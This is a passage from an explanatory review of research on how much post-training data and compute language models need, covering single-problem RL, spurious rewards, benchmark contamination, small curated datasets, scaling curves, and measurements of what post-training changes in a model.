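Training on one problem required fewer questions and answers but no less computing. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each, or 1,024 rollouts. Training on the sail problem produced its best MATH-500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million rollouts. The run on 1,209 problems peaked after 1,160 steps, or about 1.2 million rollouts.

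Much of the gain didn't depend on the reward either. When the team replaced the answer to the sail problem with a number the model could never guess, the MATH-500 score still rose to 64.4%, compared with 74.8% for the original answer in the same set of experiments. The term in the training objective that encourages varied outputs raised the score to 63.4% in 20 steps on its own.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems the improvement may come mainly from fixing the format of the model's answers, and that fixing the format also explains much of the gain from the full set. They maintain that the sail problem clearly improved the model beyond formatting. Their AIME 2024 results support this, since the score rose from 6.7% to 17.5% with the original answer but only to 9.6% with the impossible one.

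Other models responded less consistently. Training on one problem raised the six-benchmark average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 40.2%, close to the 42.8% from the full set. The average for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and to only 19.8% with the full set.

### What the teachers had already paid for

LIMO's 817 solutions came partly from DeepSeek-R1, which the team also used to identify hard problems. Muennighoff and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning on millions of samples over several stages. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the later s1.1 models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces instead of Gemini's.

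Ye and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive search for good reasoning, and contrast it with LIMO, which constructs good solutions directly. But DeepSeek had already used large-scale reinforcement learning to train one of LIMO's main teacher models. Selecting LIMO's problems also took a lot of computation, since even one attempt at each candidate problem would have required generating tens of millions of solutions.

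Distillation also depends on having a suitable teacher. With budget forcing, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, just below the 60.0% the team measured for Gemini, its teacher. A developer that already has the strongest model in a field has no better one to copy, so it can learn little from LIMO and s1 about how to produce the reasoning traces itself.

### Random and wrong rewards

The large improvement from training on one problem raises the question of how much the reward contributes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a series of progressively worse rewards. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

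| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, one problem only | 26.0 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of all the models in the study. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random and wrong rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. When the researchers repeated single-problem training on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on the others. Yiping Wang, lead author of the single-problem study, also co-wrote this one.

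Shao and colleagues found one habit that helps explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code when it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before training, its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with spurious rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Lambert, a co-author of the study, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of RLVR's effect on these models is to help them use this habit more.

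That still doesn't explain why random rewards would favour code, since their effects should roughly cancel out. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but in their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the model's probabilities. They show that clipping introduces a bias, which can strengthen already common behaviour even when the reward contains no information.

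### Memorised problems and other explanations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* for a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems in training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem word for word.

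The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in any training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen on these problems, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly damaged performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation, not general mathematical strength, explains the earlier gains. The completion test is convincing evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic test is less decisive. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and a habit that helps with one might not help with the other.

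Contamination also casts some doubt on LIMO and s1, which started from a model in the same family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and 13.3% of those from AIME 2024. The s1 team removed overlaps between its training examples and the tests, but this doesn't address any test problems in Alibaba's pretraining data. Contamination is less of a concern for LIMO because Ye and colleagues also built tests from recent Chinese examinations. On problems from a 2024 national mathematics competition, the score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Memorisation alone is unlikely to explain an improvement that large.

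Memorisation does not explain every gain from bad rewards either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two groups of reasoning tasks, even though the model almost never wrote code before or after training. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen (2026) proposes a model of how such rewards can help beyond contaminated benchmarks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with a mathematics instruction. The researchers suggest that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce.

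*Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis published in October 2026, treats the dispute over clipping, contamination and model strength as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. But it finds agreement that a model's existing tendencies can outweigh a bad reward, and that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

Some of the reported gains may have been smaller than they looked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the single-problem study and *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the figure from its developer or a standardised evaluation. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly, so better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same improvement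 without training. The critics acknowledge that the comparison is not always fair, because some of the developer's figures came from prompts that included worked examples.

Shao and colleagues had noted how sensitive Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to prompts. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default one. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the score it could reach without its official chat template. This objection applies less to LIMO and s1, because their starting model already solved about 80% of MATH-500.

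### Small datasets for agents

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the thesis to agents, which work through a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. It used 78 demonstrations, each a full record of an agent's reasoning, tool use and exchanges with a person. Sixty of the tasks came from professional developers and researchers. For the other 18, GPT-5 turned real code changes on GitHub into requests, and four doctoral students checked the requests. The demonstrations average 42,400 tokens and total about 3.3 million, more than four times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples.

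The resulting model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a benchmark released by the same group, while GLM-4.5 scored 45.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 11.9%. Xiao and colleagues also report a 53.7% improvement over models trained on 10,000 examples. If this is a relative improvement, the larger dataset led to a score of about 48%. The team chose LIMI's training tasks to cover software development and research work in depth. A larger collection of less relevant examples could easily do worse, so this comparison has the same limitation as LIMA's with Alpaca. GLM has also since reached version 5.2, and a lead over its 2025 model doesn't show how LIMI would compare with current agents.

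Tests with newer models suggest that agents continue to benefit from more demonstrations. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) increased the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to about 3,000. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, rose to 60.67% with no sign of levelling off. Three thousand demonstrations is still a small dataset, but a stronger model supplied them, as with LIMO and s1. Two possible teacher models, compared on 100 tasks, averaged 46 and 54 turns per task.

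Other teams use far more examples. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a collection of more than a million task instances for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. An agent attempts each task, and the developers keep the records that are valid and complete. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and agentic search, developers kept about 60,000 demonstrations for software engineering alone. They found that fine-tuning only on agent data made the model worse at interacting with its tools and users, because agent work also relies on following instructions, reasoning and general knowledge. Mixing in general examples throughout training substantially improved results on the agent tasks.

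## Experiments that vary the amount of post-training

LIMA, LIMO and LIMI each beat a larger dataset, but the larger datasets also differed in source and style. A cleaner test draws every example from one source, keeps the training method fixed and changes only the quantity. Researchers have run such tests on demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. More training usually helped, but it helped much more with some skills than with others.

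### A power law for demonstrations

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They used 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier if a dataset ran out. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the matching benchmark, which was GSM8K (school word problems), SubQA (questions that need two facts in sequence), HumanEval+ (programming) or IFEval (following explicit instructions).

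The scores roughly followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score rises faster with more data when b is smaller. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 48.0%, close to the 46.5% the team measured. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.095.

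| Examples | Predicted GSM8K score | Points gained by doubling | Points per 1,000 added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.8% | | |
| 1,000 | 48.0% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 52.5% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4,000 | 57.5% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 62.9% | 5.4 | 1.4 |

Each doubling of the dataset adds slightly more points than the one before but needs twice as many new examples. This can't continue forever, because the formula passes 100% at about 280,000 examples. The team also had only a handful of dataset sizes for each curve, so another slowly rising curve might fit about as well. The law is best read as describing the range they tested.

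The exponents differ widely between tasks. The table gives b for the smallest model in each family, with the relative gain from each doubling in brackets.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 (9.5%) | 4.97 (15.0%) | 5.47 (13.5%) |
| Two-step questions | 7.77 (9.3%) | 7.75 (9.4%) | 9.39 (7.7%) |
| Programming | 23.43 (3.0%) | 17.47 (4.0%) | 7.11 (10.2%) |
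| Instructions, Conifer data | 11.90 (6.0%) | 9.28 (7.8%) | 10.00 (7.2%) |
| Instructions, Dolly data | 21.12 (3.3%) | 15.15 (4.7%) | 14.54 (4.9%) |

The last two rows use the same test with different training data. Conifer's prompts contain many explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, whereas a typical Dolly prompt is a question such as how to start running. For Llama 3 8B, doubling the Conifer data helped nearly twice as much as doubling the Dolly data. The choice of examples therefore affects how much a developer gains from adding more of them. A flat result like the one LIMA got from adding Stack Exchange answers may reflect the match between data and test as much as the quantity of data.

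Larger models started higher and gained more points. On the fitted curves, going from 1,000 to 2,000 mathematics examples adds 4.7 points for Llama 3 8B and 5.5 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model reaches about 53% with 100 examples, while the smaller one needs roughly 2,500 to match that score. This is good evidence for LIMA's emphasis on pretraining, and a reason not to apply example counts from small models to frontier ones.

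### Style settles before reasoning does

To find out what models learned from the extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama 3 models trained on no examples, 100, 1,000 or the full set. GPT-4o labeled each wrong answer for formatting errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, calculation errors. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the data grew.

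That supports LIMA's claim about style but contradicts the idea that a model needs little more once its style is right. It is weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because the training and test problems come from the same collection. A model could be learning to apply what it already knows to problems of that kind. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, writing that models may improve their reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively". They ruled out a simpler explanation, that the models had memorised the GSM8K test, by finding a similar trend on GSM1k, a private benchmark of comparable problems.

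The team also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's own 1,000 examples, and this model scored 14.7% on GSM8K, against 46.5% for the one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model 0.24%. On two-step questions, it favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that a thousand general examples were enough for mathematics, even though the model got most of the problems wrong.

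### Chat, mathematics and code

A year earlier, Dong, Yuan and colleagues had tested a wider range of quantities in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three sources: 110,142 solutions to GSM8K problems, 20,022 programming examples and 86,060 chat examples that users had shared online. They trained on all of each source, and also on 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of it.

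Trained on mathematics data alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.7% on GSM8K with 430 examples and 49.1% with the full set of 110,000. The four successive quadruplings of the data added 10.0, 13.2, 7.5 and 5.7 points. The score was still rising at the full set, but the gains had begun to shrink, which the power law does not capture. The full set contains only about 7,500 different problems, each with many model-written solutions, so new problems might have helped more.

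General chat ability, by contrast, appeared somewhere between 336 and 1,344 examples and improved slowly after that. The runs that mixed all three sources show the difference, here for the 7-billion-parameter model. HumanEval tests programming, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Total examples | Of which chat | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
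| 844 | 336 | 14.8% | 11.4% | 4.41 |
| 3,376 | 1,344 | 25.8% | 14.6% | 5.24 |
| 13,512 | 5,378 | 33.0% | 9.2% | 5.52 |
| 216,224 | 86,060 | 47.5% | 14.6% | 5.76 |

The first quadrupling produced about 60% of the total improvement on MT-Bench but only a third of the improvement in mathematics. Dong and colleagues take this as support for LIMA, and the chat result does support it. But a model grades MT-Bench, and model graders give higher scores to the style that models learn first, so some of the levelling off in chat scores may come from how the test is graded.

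Programming scores moved erratically in the two smaller models. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop from 14.6% to 9.2% is a difference of nine problems. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data quadrupled.

Mixing the sources helped when data was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful. With the smallest amount of data, mixing raised the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 12.7% to 14.8%. With the full amount, it lowered the model's GSM8K score from 49.1% to 47.5% and its HumanEval score from 18.4% to 14.6%.

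Training on one source after another caused forgetting. A model that learned mathematics and code first and chat second scored 32.6% on GSM8K. The score rose to 41.9% when the team added a 256th of the mathematics and code data, about 500 of more than 100,000 examples, to the chat stage. This was enough to preserve much of the model's mathematical skill.

Tülu 3 varied the size of a complete mixture rather than of single-skill datasets, training models on progressively larger shares of its roughly one million demonstrations. The average benchmark score kept rising up to the full set, with especially large gains on GSM8K. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the mixture grew.

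### A million reasoning traces

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the reasoning experiments with the largest datasets. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most of them on 31,600 examples, to test how to choose questions, answers and teacher models. They then trained on 316 to 31,600 examples from the best recipe at each stage. Average scores rose with dataset size throughout, and better recipes scored higher at every size. The trend was clearer in mathematics and code than in science.

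This encouraged them to build a set of 1.2 million examples, including 850,000 in mathematics. Their successive public models show how much the scores changed.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| About 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

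Quantity does not account for all of this improvement. The last step added only about 20% more examples but raised the AIME 2025 score by 14.6 points, because the team had also changed the question sources, the filters and the teacher. The runs from 316 to 31,600 examples are better evidence for the effect of scale because they used a fixed recipe, but they stop well short of a million examples.

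Some of the team's findings conflict with the usual advice about small datasets. Drawing code questions from the two best sources worked better than mixing 16, whereas LIMA had stressed diversity. No method of filtering out bad answers clearly beat keeping every answer. In science, asking the teacher for 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions worked as well as asking for one answer to each of 31,600. Selecting questions carefully did help. Choosing hard ones, or ones that drew long answers, improved average scores by 4 to 6 points in code and mathematics.

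Guha and colleagues do not establish what happens when a student approaches its teacher's ability. Their teacher for the final set was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on several of the tests. Whether copied traces keep improving a student may therefore depend on how easily the student can learn from the teacher, as well as on how good the teacher is.

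### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide which type of data to buy. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. For totals of up to 20,000 examples, they spent all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons. They used the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, then the comparisons for DPO.

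With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mix had a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, training on 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons worked as well as training on 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. This supports the less-is-more thesis for demonstrations, although the result still required a good deal of preference training.

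Cutting demonstrations altogether hurt results, most clearly in mathematics. Base models often answered a problem with a bare number, and DPO penalises a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, which made step-by-step working hard to learn. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%. When the researchers read 50 responses from each model, they found that training on comparisons alone had encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but had not taught the required format.

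For these results, the team assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. In its synthetic mathematics data, a demonstration from GPT-4o cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011, which strengthens the case for comparisons. Prices for human annotation could differ a great deal. The team also bought all its comparisons in advance, while large developers collect new ones on responses from the current model. It left models above 10 billion parameters for later work.

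The number of distinct prompts matters as well as the number of comparisons. Meta found that its reward models for Llama 2 kept improving as it collected more comparisons. Tülu 3 later found that adding new prompts to the preference data improved results, but adding more pairs of responses to the same prompts did little.

### A curve for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer can train a model for longer on the tasks it already has, without collecting more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure the effect of longer training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 problems and measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each.

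They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is its starting level. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which R has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises around that point.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Its fitted values were a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70, which give the following returns.

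| GPU-hours | Share of the total possible gain |
|---|---|
| 12,500 | 56% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Doubling the compute from 12,500 GPU-hours produced about a quarter of the total gain, while the last doubling, which took 50,000 GPU-hours, produced about a twentieth.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it predicted the second half closely. They had similar success with shorter runs, predicting results at 16,000 hours from the first 8,000, and with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, predicting results at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. These forecasts are useful but somewhat easier than they sound, because by the fitted values each run had already made about 90% of its total gain when the forecast began. The shape of the curve still mattered, since an ordinary power law fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted that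 the model would eventually solve everything.

Each forecast also applies to only one training recipe. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings and fell behind later. Calculating the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, while many other popular changes mainly affected speed. Allowing longer responses, up to about 32,000 tokens, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Scout had a ceiling of 0.710 and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A run that has levelled off may therefore have reached the limit of its recipe or base model, so a developer may have good reason to change one of them and keep training.

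Before reinforcement learning, the team had also fine-tuned the model on demonstrations in the form of reasoning traces, for about 32 billion tokens in total over roughly four passes through the data. The curve therefore shows how much reinforcement learning adds after that fine-tuning. It can't show how a model would perform if it had first been trained on only a thousand demonstrations.

The team used the same problems repeatedly, so its results are more about compute than the number of tasks. *Learning from Less* (2026) summarises a separate study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in which using each problem up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. This fits the single-problem experiments on related Qwen models, which used more than a million rollouts on a tiny set of questions. A small number of tasks can support a lot of training, at least in mathematics.

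### Forecasts beyond mathematics

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such curves hold outside the subject a model trains on. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another with 5,000 programming problems added. Each of 200 training steps used 8,192 rollouts, for a total of about 1.6 million. They fitted two curves to the results, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, to see which better predicted the later results.

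One was the S-shaped curve. The other was log-linear, meaning that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points without limit. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported log-linear gains in training its Muse Spark model. The two curves were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run with added programming began to level off and fell below it.

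The disagreement matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for another doubling of compute, and a short run may not settle it. In a simplified mathematical model by Cheng and colleagues, training shifts probability towards strategies that work, and both curves closely approximate this process over a limited range of compute. A good fit over that range is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is near, or that there isn't one.

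Predictions held up well for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but were less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had seen a related problem in their runs with smaller batches (fewer rollouts per update), where scores on the held-back problems kept improving after results on other benchmarks had stalled. Their main curve shows scores on problems drawn from the training collection, where further progress is easiest to predict but least informative about a general assistant.

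Extra training in one subject can also reduce a model's other abilities. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 mathematics demonstrations lowered Gemma's performance in every other area they tested. The researchers think this happened partly because the demonstrations came from a Qwen model, whose ways of solving problems suited Gemma less well.

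A frontier developer must manage these side effects across far more skills, on models larger than any in these experiments. Its base model may need fewer examples to reach a given score, as the Llama 3 results suggest, but the developer will also be training it on harder tasks. Benchmark curves from small models can't show the net result of these two effects. They also leave out much of what users notice, such as whether a model stays reliable over a long job or admits when it doesn't know something.

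## Measurements of what post-training changes

A benchmark score can show that post-training improved a model, but not how much of the model had to change. Researchers have tried to measure the change more directly by comparing the words that base and tuned models choose, calculating how much information separates the two models, and giving base models hundreds of attempts at problems that tuned models often solve in one.

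### Where the two models choose different words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had a tuned model answer prompts, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7B ranked its chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

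The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that shape an answer, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or words of apology and refusal. In one example, the models agreed on "Chihuahua", the fact the user wanted. The models disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues see these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and they are good evidence that the base model had already learned most of the facts in these answers.

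The percentages overstate how similar the models would be in use. In a 200-token answer, 8% is 16 tokens, and the base model is given each of them before it predicts the token that follows. By the middle of the answer, it is continuing a text that already addresses the question and includes a numbered first point. On its own, it might have written another question. The count also gives every token equal weight, although one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

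Reasoning models continue to differ from ordinary ones as an answer goes on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models without such training. Disagreement fell to about 20% of token positions early in the answer, then rose and stayed near 30%. It was highest at the start of sentences, where the reasoning model wrote words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Size does not seem to be the main reason, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the large one much more often than the ordinary models did.

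How much post-training changes a model also depends on the training method. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin's measurement on mathematics and reasoning tasks. Supervised fine-tuning left the base model's top-ranked token unchanged at 78.9% of positions, and reinforcement learning with GRPO changed it at far fewer positions than fine-tuning did.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning such a small set of tokens can account for. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

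Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions, and using the base model's own first choice at the disputed positions brought accuracy to only 14.7%. Few tokens changed, but the researchers had to run the trained model at every step to know which tokens to use.

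### Prompting instead of training

If a base model mainly lacks the right style, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three sample answers, and called the method URIAL. Each sample answer engages with the question, gives details, often in a numbered list, and ends with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the resulting responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

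With a plain template, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90. URIAL raised this to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, above the official tuned model's 4.44. However, the graders could have been rewarding the polished style of the sample answers. Lin and colleagues also say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, and got less favourable results.

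| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL nearly matched post-training for Llama 2 but fell well behind for Llama 3 and GPT-4. Lin and colleagues had expected strong base models to need less tuning. These results suggest that developers of stronger models also gained more from post-training, although Meta changed both the base model and the post-training between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

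The second-turn scores are low partly because the prompt contained no two-turn conversations. Adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, much as adding 30 dialogues had improved LIMA's multi-turn responses, but the tuned version of the model scored 7.73. Adding more high-quality sample answers also helped, up to about 10 to 30 of them.

Some of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings, which always take the most probable token and discourage repetition. With these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did well under a much wider range of settings, so part of what post-training adds is robustness to sampling settings, which a test under one favourable setting can't detect.

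### Changing only the last layer

A language model's final layer turns its internal representation of the text into a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used this layer to separate style from deeper changes. They froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained an adjustment to the last layer so that the model's token probabilities matched the chat version's as closely as possible. They call whatever this adjustment can capture "superficial knowledge", because the frozen layers still process the text exactly as before.

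The adjustment reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on tests of toxic and harmful responses. On average, it recovered 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 58% on GSM8K. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the GSM8K score from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version.

One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the adjusted last layer, it worked out the cost of each item in turn, getting $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly added them up to $894. The chat model took the same steps and got the correct total, $694. A step-by-step format can lead a model to the right steps without making its arithmetic reliable.

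The split depends on what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the term to changes in the last layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B, the result was neither compact nor accurate compared with other ways of adapting the model. Chen's method would count a change elsewhere in the network as deep even if it were small and simple.

### Counting the information

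Task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, avoids that choice because the program may change the model in any way. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. For a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program, len(P) is its length in bits, and P_θ is the same program with free use of the model θ. C(T_δ) is the complexity when the program cannot use the model. The difference between the complexities with and without the model is the information the model contains about the task.

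Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if b bits are enough to reach the score δ, or formally, if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. In this notation, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ), but a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them for a fairly small b and fairly high δ.

The measurements are upper limits, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. The researchers built many programs in Python, didn't count standard software libraries toward their length, and kept each program unless another was both shorter and scored higher. The shortest of these contain a compressed prompt. Longer ones contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model when they run, and the longest contain changes to the model's weights.

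Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at about 151 kilobytes, brought it to 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. The amount of information needed therefore depends heavily on the target score.

Post-training greatly reduced the program length the models needed to get close to their best scores. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes on IFEval. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K up to 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for either model. Their best scores also rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on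 GSM8K. Both developers had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which may explain some of the effect.

These results support the hypothesis when the gains are large and the tasks are familiar. They also describe how post-training helps users, who can get a good answer with a short request because the weights now contain information they would otherwise have to supply.

### Short answers that are expensive to find

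A safe's six-digit combination takes about 20 bits to write down. Each extra digit adds only 3.3 bits but makes the search for the combination ten times as long.

Task complexity measures the length of the program that adapts a model, not the work of finding that program. The 4,358 bits that adapted Olmo3-32B therefore don't include the work of writing and collecting the training data, or the runs in which the researchers tried other programs. A developer has to do all of that work, and for tasks where nobody yet has good examples, finding them may be most of it.

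Supervised fine-tuning can be much easier than reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, because a demonstration gives the right token at every position. If every attempt in reinforcement learning fails, the grades give no hint about what would have worked.

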